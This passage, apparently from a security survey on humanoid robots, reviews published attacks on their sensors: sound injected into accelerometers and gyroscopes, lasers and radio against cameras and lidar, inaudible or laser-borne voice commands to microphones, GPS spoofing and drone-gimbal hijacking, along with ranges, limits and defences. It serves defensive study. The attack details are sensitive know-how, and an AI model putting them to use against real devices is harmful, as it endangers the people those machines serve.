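The attacker has less reliable control with aliasing than with clipping. The constant false reading can lie anywhere between −A and +A, depending on where in the tone's cycle the sensor takes its readings, which the attacker does not know. The sensor's clock also drifts. If it speeds up from 100 to 100.01 readings a second, the apparent frequency of the 10,000-hertz tone changes from 0 to −1 hertz, because the formula multiplies the drift by n, which is 100 here. The constant false reading becomes a slow oscillation.

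### Accelerometers on the bench

Trippel and colleagues tested 40 accelerometers, two each of 20 models from five manufacturers. They fixed the sensors to a table in an acoustic isolation chamber, hung a speaker 10 centimetres above them, and played tones at around 110 decibels. They counted a model as affected if its readings fluctuated or shifted by at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity.

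Fifteen models gave fluctuating readings, a sign of a weak filter, and 13 gave a steady offset, a sign of clipping. Eleven models showed both errors. The three that showed neither error were all automotive sensors from one manufacturer, whose other two models erred by no more than 0.15 g. Trippel and colleagues note that most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the rest.

To show how well they could shape a reading, the researchers made sensors output a signal that spelled "WALNUT" when plotted. With aliasing, this worked for only one or two seconds on digital accelerometers, whose converters had inexact timing, and for tens of seconds on analog ones connected to an accurate converter. With clipping, it worked indefinitely. They call the aliasing attack "output biasing" and the clipping attack "output control". Both names describe the sensor's output, not levels on the scale of leverage.

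The researchers also used clipping to take over a toy car. A phone app drove the car forward or backward, or stopped it, depending on how the user tilted the phone. The researchers left the phone upright and played a sound file through its own speaker. The false tilt readings made the app send the car forward, stop it and reverse it. This counts as command, although the attacker could give only three orders. It worked because the app turned the phone's accelerometer readings into driving orders. A humanoid's IMU readings are not normally used as orders.

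### Sensors inside finished products

In their laboratory tests, Trippel and colleagues could read the sensor's output and adjust the tone to match. An attacker targeting a finished product can usually observe only its behavior. Tu and colleagues therefore tested 25 devices without opening most of them or reading their sensors directly, and looked for methods that would still work as the clock drifted.

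Tu and colleagues mainly targeted the gyroscope. Software adds up the rotation it measures over time to work out which way a device is facing. A slow false oscillation makes this heading swing one way and then back, with no lasting effect. They found two ways to make the error accumulate.

In a side-swing attack, the attacker turns the volume up while the false rotation goes in the desired direction and down when it reverses. If the oscillation peaks at A and the attacker silences the unwanted half completely, the average false rotation is A/π, or about 0.32 × A. A motionless phone registered a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds under this attack.

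The switching attack changes the pitch instead. In the earlier example, tones just below and just above 10,000 hertz both appear as slow waves, but the waves run in opposite directions. If the attacker switches tones just as the false rotation is about to reverse, the wave retraces its path and the false rotation continues in the same direction. The average false rotation is then 2A/π, twice as much as before. In an experiment on a different phone, the average reached 58% of the peak, compared with 15% in the side-swing test.

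Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices. The researchers report "implicit control" of 17, meaning they could push the device's actions in a chosen direction through its sensor. They had very limited control of two more, could only make another four malfunction, and had no effect on the last two. The degree of "implicit control" varied, as the individual demonstrations show.

| Device | What the attack did | Leverage |
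|---|---|---|
| Two self-balancing scooters, wheels off the ground | Set the direction and speed of the motor | Steering of the motor only |
| Self-balancing unicycle, wheel off the ground | Tilted it slightly in the chosen direction | Bias |
| Small balancing robot, through its gyroscope | Made it speed up in the chosen direction | Bias |
| Another balancing robot, through its accelerometer | Made it stop working and fall | Disruption |
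| Virtual-reality headset | Turned the user's view about one axis | Steering of the view |
| Virtual-reality app on a phone | Aimed the view at several targets | Steering of the view |
| Google Maps on a phone | Turned the displayed heading one way, then back | Steering of the heading |

The scooters' wheels were in the air during the test, so the motor could not change the scooter's tilt, and the feedback loop that would have operated on the ground was missing. Tu and colleagues add that a rider's movements, even unintended ones, could counter the attack. Although the scooters look like the closest match to a balancing humanoid, the two small robots are better evidence about balancing machines. The attackers made one robot accelerate and the other fall, but did not choose where either ended up.

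In the navigation test, a malicious app played the tones through the phone's own speaker. The app could read the gyroscope without asking for permission, so it adjusted the tones automatically as the clock drifted. The map turned slightly more than a full circle in 32 seconds, then almost as far in the other direction. The attack changed the direction the map displayed but not the phone's measured position. It also required software on the phone, which someone nearby with only a speaker would not have.

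The effect of an attack depended heavily on how the device used its readings. An electric screwdriver controlled its motor according to its heading and never corrected that heading, so the false value remained after the sound stopped. Two camera stabilisers compared their tilt with the direction of gravity, which limited how far the attackers could turn them. A humanoid's state estimator can use gravity in the same way to limit errors in roll and pitch, but gravity gives no information about which way the robot is facing. Even a crude attack can have a predictable result. The researchers could only disturb a soldering iron's accelerometer, but the iron treated any movement as a sign that someone had picked it up, so it left sleep mode and heated its tip. They classify this as denial of service, but on the scale of leverage it is at least bias, because the attacker could choose to make the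 iron heat up.

Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers withstand most sound-induced gyroscope oscillations faster than about 5 hertz. An attacker who wants to do more than add noise therefore needs to create a slow or steady error, which is harder to maintain as the clock drifts.

### What limits the attacker

Distance is the most obvious limit on these attacks. Using a 50-watt amplifier and a horn to direct the sound, Tu and colleagues could produce a visible effect from at most 7.8 metres away. The median maximum distance for the 23 affected devices was 1.6 metres, and two responded only when the speaker was right against them. Controlling a device required a stronger signal, so side-swing attacks worked at roughly half these distances and switching attacks at roughly a third.

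Adding speakers would extend the range. Sound pressure from a small source halves each time the distance doubles, so in theory eight identical speakers playing exactly in phase would reach eight times as far as one. Tu and colleagues caution that the real gain depends on how the speakers are arranged. An array would also be harder to hide, and Xiao and colleagues think the audio amplifiers in these experiments already make the equipment less portable.

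The housing around a sensor can weaken the effect. Trippel and colleagues tested one accelerometer model by itself and inside two phones. The largest false reading was 1.9 g for the bare sensor, 2 g in one phone and 0.4 g in the other. The resonant frequency shifted only slightly, so an attacker who knew the sensor model would still know roughly which tones to try.

In the WALNUT tests, both units of every model behaved the same, which suggests that an attack practiced on one device would work on another of the same model, though two units are a small sample. The clock is less predictable. In one phone, the frequency the attacker had to match varied over a range of about 10 hertz in three hours, possibly because the phone warmed up. It usually changed by less than 1 hertz in a minute or two, so an attack could run briefly without correction.

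The attacker also has to observe the target's response. Tu and colleagues watched the motors or the display, inferred the sensor's output from them, and tuned the tone by hand, which usually took 10 to 60 seconds. They acknowledge that a moving target would be harder to aim at and to interpret. With a walking humanoid, the attacker would have to separate the effect of the sound from the normal sway of each step, and the robot might fall before the attacker found the right tone. An attacker therefore seems much more likely to disrupt the robot, or introduce a rough bias, than to steer it.

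A hand-tuned oscillation is also probably too crude to produce the hidden errors described by control theory. It could still topple a robot, but the estimator would probably register large residuals as the robot lost balance. An automatic attack with live access to the sensor would come closer to producing hidden errors, but an attacker with that access may have easier options.

### Defences and their costs

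Keeping the sound out protects against both faults. Tu and colleagues cite tests by Soobramaney and colleagues, who surrounded seven gyroscopes with 12 millimetres of microfibrous metallic cloth. The cloth easily reduced the noise that sound induced in the output by 65%, and by up to 90%. Because sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, a 90% reduction would force an attacker with the same speaker to come about ten times closer. However, the cloth is several times thicker than a typical chip is wide, which is a serious drawback in a phone but perhaps acceptable in the torso of a humanoid.

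Better sensor hardware would remove the cause. A low-pass filter with a lower cutoff stops aliasing, but it also prevents the sensor from measuring real high-frequency vibrations. Stiffer springs move the resonance further from the frequencies the filter lets through, but they make the sensor less sensitive, since by the formulas above doubling the natural frequency cuts the displacement to a quarter. Preventing clipping requires either an amplifier that tolerates larger signals, which takes up more space and power, or a second filter in front of the amplifier. The chip manufacturer has to make these changes. A digital filter in the robot's software can't replace them, because by then the fast tone has already turned into a slow signal that looks like movement. Tu and colleagues found that many sensors had an analog filter according to their datasheets and were still vulnerable, perhaps because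 the cutoff was too high.

For some existing sensors, Trippel and colleagues propose changing when the converter takes its readings. Randomised sampling adds a small random delay to each reading, so the readings fall at different points of the false wave and a moving average largely cancels it. A related method averages two readings taken half a cycle apart. If the false wave adds 0.3 g to the first, it subtracts 0.3 g from the second, so the average is close to the true value. Both methods weakened the attack on two analog accelerometers, but neither helps against clipping, which creates the offset before the converter takes a reading. Both methods also require software that can control when the converter samples. Tu and colleagues warn that small timing errors could reduce accuracy and accumulate, and suggest varying the sampling rate instead, which would make the false signal hard to predict.

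A robot can also carry several motion sensors. Sensors with different resonant frequencies are harder to attack with a single tone than identical ones. However, Xiao and colleagues rate the cost, usability impact and maintenance burden of redundancy as high. Adding an IMU to a drone, for instance, means changing the circuit board and the flight software. They suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to build several sensing masses with different resonances into one accelerometer.

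Extra sensors help only if the robot does something useful when they disagree. Yedla Ravi, Kabir and Ray (2025), in *HEMA*, describe a small teaching vehicle on which students can try acoustic attacks. Its wheel-speed sensor can reveal that the motion sensor is wrong, but without a countermeasure the vehicle still moves erratically. A humanoid with only two measurements of tilt could tell that one was false but not which, the problem that Fawzi and colleagues described. Stopping is a reasonable response for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid mid-step needs a trustworthy tilt reading to stop safely.

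### Whether current sensors are still susceptible

Researchers still reported successful attacks in 2025 and 2026. *Siren Song* (2025) describes acoustic attacks on the accelerometers of extended-reality headsets. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound against the gyroscopes that stabilise drone cameras. It notes that the attacker cannot be sure which way the camera will turn, because that depends on when the gyroscope takes its readings. The uncertainty about phase in the WALNUT experiments therefore remains a practical obstacle. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concludes that combining sensors further reduces the effect of such attacks on vehicles in use.

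These results show that the weakness persisted after the 2017 and 2018 studies. They are less informative about the newest chips, since a product on sale in 2026 may contain a sensor designed years earlier. A robot maker can't easily tell from a datasheet whether a sensor is vulnerable. According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers test mainly for accuracy under the signals a sensor is meant to measure, and datasheets leave out its response to other signals. The maker of a humanoid would have to play tones at the finished robot, because its housing and circuit boards can weaken the sound or add resonances.

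## Laboratory tests of cameras, lidar, microphones and satellite navigation

A humanoid robot needs cameras, lidar, microphones and satellite receivers to find objects, avoid obstacles, hear instructions and work out where it is. It can often stay upright without them, because its balance depends mainly on motion and joint sensors. An attack on one of them is therefore more likely to change where the robot goes or what it tries to do than to knock it over. The attacker's control over that change ranges from almost none, when dazzling a camera, to giving the robot a complete spoken order through its microphone.

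### Cameras

An image sensor is a grid of cells that collect electric charge when light falls on them. A circuit converts each cell's charge into a brightness value. A cell can hold only a limited charge, and once a laser has filled it, the cell outputs its maximum value whatever is in front of the camera. Scattering inside the lens spreads the glare to neighbouring cells. Blinding a camera this way counts as disruption. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, by Xu, Han and colleagues, reviews 71 papers on cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. It leaves out attacks that merely block a sensor, partly because they are usually easy to detect.

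A flickering laser gives the attacker slightly more choice. Many small cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image one row after another. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows and exposes each row only very briefly. A 2-millisecond flash from a red laser then colours about 100 rows, leaving a red stripe across a tenth of the picture's height. To keep the stripe over one object, the attacker has to flash the laser at the same point in every frame. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the laser flashes 30.1 times a second, the stripe drifts across the whole picture in about six seconds. Clock drift causes a similar problem in sound attacks on motion sensors. A well-timed stripe might change the apparent colour of a signal light and so bias the robot, but a drifting one mostly damages the image.

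An attacker with a projector can add a picture instead of a stripe. If the projector casts a false obstacle onto a wall, the camera correctly records what is there, so this is scene manipulation. In the projection attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, the devices were smaller than a mug, cost less than $1,000 and worked from more than 5 metres away. The attacks made vehicles misjudge objects and traffic lanes. A false lane can steer a lane-following vehicle, so projection can reach the level of bias. However, people nearby could usually see the light, and the picture fades in strong sunshine because a projector can only add light to a surface.

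Radio interference affects the camera after the light has reached it. The circuit tracks and cables that carry the image to the processor also act as antennas. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), these pick up the most energy when the attacker's frequency matches a resonance of the circuit, and more power makes the false signal more likely to dominate the real one. An earlier attack of this kind, GlitchHiker (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023, cited in *Talking to the Airgap*, 2025), targeted the transmission of the image signal.

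*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes the visible effects of these attacks as noisy pixels and coloured strips. Each cell in a camera's sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and software infers the colour from the cell's place in the grid. The strips probably appear when interference makes the software lose a row and match the following rows with the wrong filters. The attacker damages the picture this way but has little control over what it shows.

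Some sensors allow finer control. In a charge-coupled device, or CCD, the charges move across the chip to a shared output, and interference can add to them on the way. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) describes how researchers used this to put the logo of a computing society into an otherwise empty image. They had to match each part of their signal to one sample of the sensor, and a timing error would shift the picture. Most robot cameras now use CMOS sensors, which read out their cells differently, so this result does not show that an attacker could do the same to a humanoid's camera. Many radio attacks on sensors are also limited to very close range.

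Sound can also spoil a picture, provided the camera has a stabiliser. A stabiliser measures the camera's rotation with a gyroscope and moves the lens or sensor to compensate. In the attack known as Poltergeist, sound makes the gyroscope register a false rotation, and the stabiliser moves the optics of a camera that is standing still. The length of the resulting blur is roughly

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × false rotation rate × exposure time

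With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of 0.02 seconds, each point in the image smears over 10 pixels. Xu and colleagues note that such blur can make vision software misclassify objects. Bright light shortens the exposure and therefore the blur, and a camera without a stabiliser is immune to the attack. The attacker also cannot be sure of the direction of the false movement, as with the drone cameras in *Banshee*.

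### Placing false points in a lidar scan

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its echo:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. The lidar scans the pulse across its surroundings to build a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions. The receiver cannot distinguish its own echo from any other pulse of the same wavelength, so a stronger pulse from an attacker can replace the real one.

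To place a false point, an attacker must get a pulse to the lidar at the right nanosecond, while the lidar is measuring in the right direction. An attacker who sends back each pulse on receiving it can only place points at or beyond their own device, because the reply cannot arrive sooner than a reflection from that device. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a way round this limit. The Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar common in research, fired its pulses in a fixed sequence, so an attacker could detect one pulse with a light sensor, predict the following ones, and time false echoes to form a chosen shape.

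For years, attackers could inject only about 200 false points into a lidar scan. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that used improved optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 from up to 10 metres away, enough to draw the outline of a car or a person. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans. The false car has about as many points as a real one, so the attacker no longer needs to find a weakness in the model that recognises objects.

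The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars in the injection tests on which researchers could choose the pattern of false points. Another old model fired two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam was too wide to reach one receiver without the other, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance. Newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, or send pulses in coded pairs and reject echoes that do not match the code. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. If the timing varies by 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land anywhere within a 15-metre span.

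Without that timing, the researchers could only flood the newer lidars with pulses and count the false points, which ranged from 28 on one model to more than 19,000 on another. Flooding one of the newer sensors, the Intel RealSense L515, a laser depth camera with a range of 9 metres, injected 321 points, about 0.1% of the measurements the attack could have affected. This result is encouraging for indoor robots, but it comes from one model released in 2019. Many other depth cameras calculate distance by comparing two ordinary images, so an attacker has no return pulse to forge but could still damage the images.

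### Removing real points

Flooding a lidar with pulses is more dangerous than scattering false points, because it can make real objects disappear. If the attacker's pulses come faster than the lidar's, at least one arrives during every measurement, and the points on a pedestrian move to random distances. The attacker does not need to know the lidar's timing. Coding the lidar's pulses makes the attack harder, but a rapid train of pulses contains pairs with many different spacings, and some match the code by chance. More pulses produce more matches, until the attacker's laser overheats and weakens.

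In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues solved the overheating problem by firing their laser only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. They removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree window on two lidars that use coded pulses. A third lidar's code was simple enough that an ordinary flood of pulses could defeat it.

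They then tried the attack on a moving car. An infrared camera tracked the light from the car's lidar, and a motor kept the attack laser aimed at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. Against a lidar with randomly timed but uncoded pulses, they hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car, driving at 60 km/h, was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance. Against a lidar with coded pulses, the attack at the same speed succeeded every time beyond 40 metres and half the time between 20 and 30 metres. It may have added nothing at the shorter range, because the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time there even without an attack.

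Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also let the false data control a small self-driving vehicle with an older lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack removed the inflatable car from the lidar scan, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The attacker had limited control over the vehicle's movement and could choose roughly where it would stop, but removing an obstacle only made it more likely to continue on its planned path. The vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone, and a robot that also used cameras to detect them might have noticed the inflatable car.

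Radio interference can affect lidar too. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five lidar models in *PhantomLiDAR*. By interfering with the receiving circuit, they shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres and, on one model, the VLP-16, injected more than 16,000 points, some in patterns they chose. They could also hide an object from 5 metres away without aiming precisely.

Some of the strongest effects came from the lidar's own safety checks. A lidar monitors its temperature, voltage and motor, because a laser that stopped moving could injure someone's eyes. When Jin and colleagues corrupted the monitoring sensors, a lidar could discard its measurements. When they corrupted the sensor that tracks the beam's motion, two models shut down, and someone had to restart them by hand after the interference stopped. Shielding only the ranging circuit would not prevent these attacks. The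 attacker needed a radio amplifier and a similar lidar for finding a frequency that worked.

### Misleading a robot about its position

Many robots use lidar to track their own movement. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and finds the shift that best aligns them. If the walls ahead appear half a metre closer, the robot has probably moved half a metre forward. A false wall that moves between scans can therefore cause the software to register movement when the robot is stationary.

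*SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first real-world attack of this kind on a lidar robot travelling a long distance. Early attacks worked mainly in places with few features, because in a furnished room or a city street the many real points outweigh the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tried to overcome this by injecting a false flat or L-shaped wall, whose points all pull the position estimate in a similar direction. The wall moves back and forth, but little enough between scans that the software does not reject it as implausible. In a real-world test in surroundings with many features, this disrupted a position estimate that two older methods had left unchanged.

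The attack counts as bias at most, because Nagata and colleagues call a trial successful if the position error passes a threshold, which is much easier than bringing the robot to a chosen place. The attack also needs false points at chosen distances, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could produce only on an old lidar. Random pulse timing should therefore make the attack much harder.

As a defence, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate with the movement measured by inertial sensors. When the two disagree too much, the robot switches from the lidar to the inertial estimate until the attack ends. This method detected the position errors with more than 90% accuracy and needs no new hardware. The inertial estimate drifts, so it can replace the lidar only for a while. The defence also assumes that the inertial sensors are not under attack, but an attacker with a loudspeaker as well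 as a laser might interfere with them too.

Two other defences from 2026 try to recover the real measurements. A lidar normally records the returning light over time, keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. During a flood of false pulses, the real echo is often still in the discarded part. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that many lidars take several measurements at once. The attacker's wide beam puts the same pattern into all the receivers, while real echoes differ according to what each laser hits. Subtracting the common pattern left some false pulses behind and removed some real ones, so the researchers trained a neural network to separate the two. It recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving. The method needs the raw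 light recordings, which most lidars on sale do not output.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip designed to use a stronger code, sending pairs of pulses with a random spacing and a random ratio of strengths, such as 5 to 3. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same, and a false pair has to match both the spacing and the ratio. In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the check preserved 73% of the measurements under attack, compared with none without it. But the researchers imitated the code by scanning the scene twice with different laser strengths and checking the recordings afterwards. The chip has not yet done this live. They tested indoors against one kind of flood, and they note that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a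 different defence.

### Microphones

A microphone contains a thin membrane that bends with changes in air pressure, and a circuit that turns the bending into a voltage. Ideally the voltage is proportional to the pressure. Real microphones deviate slightly, and their output also contains a small term proportional to the square of the pressure:

output = a × s + b × s²

where s is the incoming sound, and a and b are constants, b much smaller than a. DolphinAttack, an experiment from the 2010s, used the squared term to send speech that people cannot hear. The attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone follow a speech signal m:

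s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

The frequency f is too high for human ears. Squaring this sound gives

s² = ½ × (1 + 2m + m²) + a part that oscillates at 2f

The microphone's filter removes everything near f and 2f. The remaining signal includes b × m, the original speech, and some distortion from m². The voice assistant receives a spoken order that nobody in the room heard. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe the same kind of distortion in amplifiers and analog-to-digital converters.

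DolphinAttack and a similar experiment worked from 2 to 175 centimetres away. Making the tone louder adds little range, because the loudspeaker's response also has a squared term, which makes the speech audible. Roy and colleagues spread the signal over 61 small speakers and reached 7.6 metres, where audible speech again limited the range.

Attackers can target microphones from much further away with light. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that microphones of the kind used in phones and smart speakers respond to changes in a laser's brightness as if they were changes in air pressure. An attacker can therefore play a recorded voice command by varying the brightness of a beam aimed at the microphone's opening. With a 5-milliwatt laser, about as strong as a laser pointer, they controlled many smart-home devices. Phones and tablets needed about 60 milliwatts. With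 a telephoto lens, they succeeded at 110 metres, the longest distance they could safely test. They also attacked devices through closed windows and from another building.

The devices rarely checked who was speaking, so Sugawara and colleagues were able to unlock front doors, open garage doors and start cars connected to the owner's account. Some systems required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. The attacker needed a clear line of sight to the microphone, and a device of the same model to learn where the microphone opening was. Lights on the target device showed when it had accepted a command.

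If a robot obeys speech, an attacker can use either method to give it orders. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which a false spoken order gives a vehicle a new destination. The vehicle's own planner then drives it there, so the attacker doesn't need to control its motion. A walking humanoid would be a harder target than a smart speaker on a shelf, because the beam has to stay on the microphone's small opening while the robot moves. A robot with several microphones might also detect that only one of them received the order, although ultrasound could reach them all. The most direct remedy is for the robot to verify who is speaking and ask for confirmation before any risky action, which works however the false speech entered the microphone.

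### Satellite navigation

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. For each satellite,

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. An error of 100 nanoseconds in one signal's travel time changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 30 metres.

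The civilian GPS signal has a published format and carries no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can generate a convincing copy. The real signals are very weak by the time they arrive from space. Xu and colleagues explain that the attacker transmits a stronger copy, the receiver switches to it, and the attacker then changes the apparent travel times or the broadcast satellite positions. Professional GPS simulators cost $20,000 to $50,000, but one experiment on autonomous vehicles used a pen-sized device that cost $223 and worked from 40 metres away.

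An attacker can steer a vehicle to the wrong destination by sending false satellite signals that shift its apparent position slightly and continuously, so that its navigation system still shows it following its route. An even simpler attack works on drones programmed to land whenever they enter a no-fly zone, because a false signal that places them in one will make them land. These attacks don't affect a humanoid robot in a kitchen, since satellite signals rarely work indoors and such a robot navigates by cameras, lidar or motion sensors.

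Authentication makes satellite navigation signals harder to forge, but an attacker can still replay real ones. Europe's Galileo system broadcasts data that lets a receiver check that the satellite positions and times are genuine. This stops an attacker from inventing those messages, but it does not prove when the signal should have arrived. An attacker can record the real signals and rebroadcast them a moment later, and the messages will still be genuine. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver computes the position of the attacker's recording antenna and a time that is slightly behind. To make the receiver compute an arbitrary position, the attacker must delay each satellite's signal separately, which takes better equipment. A receiver with an accurate clock can detect large delays, and one that also measures its own movement can reject sudden jumps in position.

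### Why a microphone gives more leverage than a camera

The ranges below come from different experiments, so they show what researchers have achieved and not the furthest possible distance.

| Target and method | Access needed | Range in tests | Precision | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, laser or projector | View of the lens or of a surface in its view | More than 5 m for projection | Glare or stripes; a projector can show a chosen picture | Disruption, sometimes bias |
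| Camera, radio interference | Antenna near the wiring, suitable frequency | Often centimetres for radio attacks on sensors | Noise and strips; a chosen logo on a CCD | Disruption |
| Camera stabiliser, sound | Loudspeaker nearby | Up to 7.8 m for gyroscopes in other devices | Blur, hard to direct | Disruption |
| Older lidar, timed laser | Line of sight, predictable pulses | 10 m in pattern tests | Tens of centimetres | Bias, or narrow steering |
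| Newer lidar, rapid laser pulses | Line of sight; scan timing if pulses carry a code | Up to 110 m | Chosen region, random distances | Disruption or bias |
| Lidar, radio interference | Antenna nearby, similar lidar for practice | 5 m for hiding an object | Chosen patterns on one older model | Disruption or bias |
| Microphone, ultrasound | Speaker nearby, robot that obeys speech | 1.75 m; 7.6 m with 61 speakers | Whole sentences | Command |
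| Microphone, laser | Line of sight to the opening, robot that obeys speech | 110 m | Whole sentences | Command |
| Satellite receiver, false signals | Stronger transmitter, robot that uses satellite position | 40 m | Gradual shifts in position | Steering |

Although their physics is no more precise than that of the others, the microphone attacks reach the highest level because speech carries instructions. Speech recognition is designed to cope with noise, accents and bad microphones, so it corrects the distortion in an attacker's recording of "open the door" and passes the intended command to the planner.

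Noise and glare mostly remove information from a camera image without adding a new instruction for the robot. Its behavioural model has to choose an action with less evidence, so the attacker cannot easily predict the outcome. Adding a false object to the image would require far more control. Telephone-quality speech has 8,000 samples a second, whereas a small video image of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has more than 9 million pixel values a second. An attacker who interferes through the wiring has to set many of those values correctly, at the right time, for the object to look real from one frame to the next.

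The robot's software also affects what an attacker can do through each sensor. An attacker can't use the microphone to command a robot that takes no spoken orders, but could show a written order to the camera of a robot whose model follows written instructions.

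## Tests on whole machines with conventional controllers

A controller corrects for a false sensor reading as if it were a real movement. The correction moves the machine, and the sensors then measure that movement too. Researchers have tested the effects on drones, stabilised cameras, headsets and a surgical robot.

A simple loop shows why good control is no protection by itself. Suppose a controller keeps a camera level by pushing back L times as hard as the tilt it measures. Let p be the tilt that a gust of wind would cause without the controller, and d the error in the measured tilt. The camera then settles at

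tilt = (p − L × d) / (1 + L)

With L = 9, a gust that would have tilted the camera 10 degrees tilts it only 1 degree. But a false reading of 10 degrees tilts the camera 9 degrees in the opposite direction. A larger L makes the camera steadier in wind but also makes it follow the false reading more closely.

A false signal passes through more stages in a real machine. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divides a drone into the sensor's moving parts, the sampling circuit, a driver with a digital filter, the software that combines sensor readings and controls the drone's attitude, the motor controller and the body. Any of these can weaken or distort the false signal before it affects the flight.

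### One drone fell and another kept flying

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) played tones at 15 models of gyroscope and found seven that resonated. For five of the other eight, the datasheets listed resonant frequencies that the researchers could not find in their tests, so those models may still be susceptible. They then built two drones with susceptible gyroscopes and open-source flight software. They fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope and switched on the sound while the drone was in the air. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other was unaffected.

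The crashes resulted from how the flight software used the readings. For each axis, it computed a correction from three terms. The proportional term depends on the difference between the rotation the pilot wants and the rotation the gyroscope measures. The integral term adds up past differences, but its default setting was so low that it hardly mattered here. The derivative term responds to changes in the measured rotation and normally prevents the drone from overshooting. Under attack, the reading swung rapidly between positive and negative values. A jump from +A to −A is a change of 2A, so the derivative term could add a large correction even when the drone had barely moved.

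The software did not filter or check the raw readings. The motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum values, so the pilot's throttle could have almost no effect. In the flight that Son and colleagues recorded in detail, the drone dropped as soon as the sound started and could not climb, although the pilot kept the throttle up. It rose again once the sound stopped.

A weaker attack would probably have been enough. When the researchers fed scaled-down copies of the recorded readings into the control software, copies at 37% of the original strength still drove all four motor commands through their full range. They calculated that a source producing 140 decibels at one metre could bring the drone down from about 37 metres away. They did not test this, and they note that aiming sound at a flying drone is difficult.

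The second drone's gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures heading. Son and colleagues attribute the drone's survival to its magnetometer, an electronic compass that also measures heading. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test the compass's effect separately. The drone might have stayed in the air without a compass, because a quadrotor can stay level with a wrong heading but not with a wrong roll or pitch reading. The two drones also ran different flight software.

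The attacker disrupted the flight of the drone that crashed, choosing when it fell but not which way it tipped or where it landed.

### Making a camera follow the wrong person

A machine that keeps working during an attack can give the attacker more control. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised stabiliser that turns the whole camera until its gyroscope measures no rotation. Since the gyroscope's reading is the sum of the true and false rotations, this happens when

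true rotation = −false rotation

So the camera physically turns and takes accurate pictures of a view its user did not choose. In their review of attacks on robotic vehicles, Xu and colleagues call this a multi-round attack path, in which a false reading makes the machine move and the movement changes what another sensor correctly records.

*Banshee* uses this effect against drones that follow a person. The tracking software searches near the person's last known or predicted position, because they normally move only a little between one image and the next. If the camera turns suddenly, somebody else may be closer to that position, and the software may start following them instead. An attacker could use this to lead a drone away from its owner.

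The attacker cannot predict which way a tone will first turn the camera, so *Banshee* adds a second feedback loop. The attacker measures the camera's movement and, whenever it starts to turn the wrong way, shifts the tone by half a cycle, which reverses the false rotation. In 100 bench trials, this consistently turned the camera in the chosen direction.

For the full attack, the attacker has to practise on an identical gimbal beforehand. During the attack, they have to measure the positions of the drone and both people, and find out where the camera is pointing, either from an IMU hidden on the gimbal or from an outside camera. A computer uses these measurements to simulate the drone's tracker and plans the sound four times a second. On the most thoroughly tested gimbal, one tone turned the camera about ten times as strongly sideways as in pitch or roll, so the second person had to be beside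 the first in the camera's view.

*Banshee* tested five trackers, first in simulation and then on a real gimbal. The results below are for that gimbal and its simulated version.

| Tracker | What it relies on | Switched, simulation | Switched or lost target, simulation | Switched, sound through air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | Motion | 59% | 94% | 6 of 10 |
| UCMCTrack | Motion, with correction for camera movement | 69% | 93% | 10 of 10 |
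| KCF | Appearance near the last position | 70% | 94% | 7 of 10 |
| SiamRPN | Appearance, compared by a neural network | 83% | 89% | 9 of 10 |
| DaSiamRPN | As above, with training on similar-looking objects | 93% | 98% | 10 of 10 |

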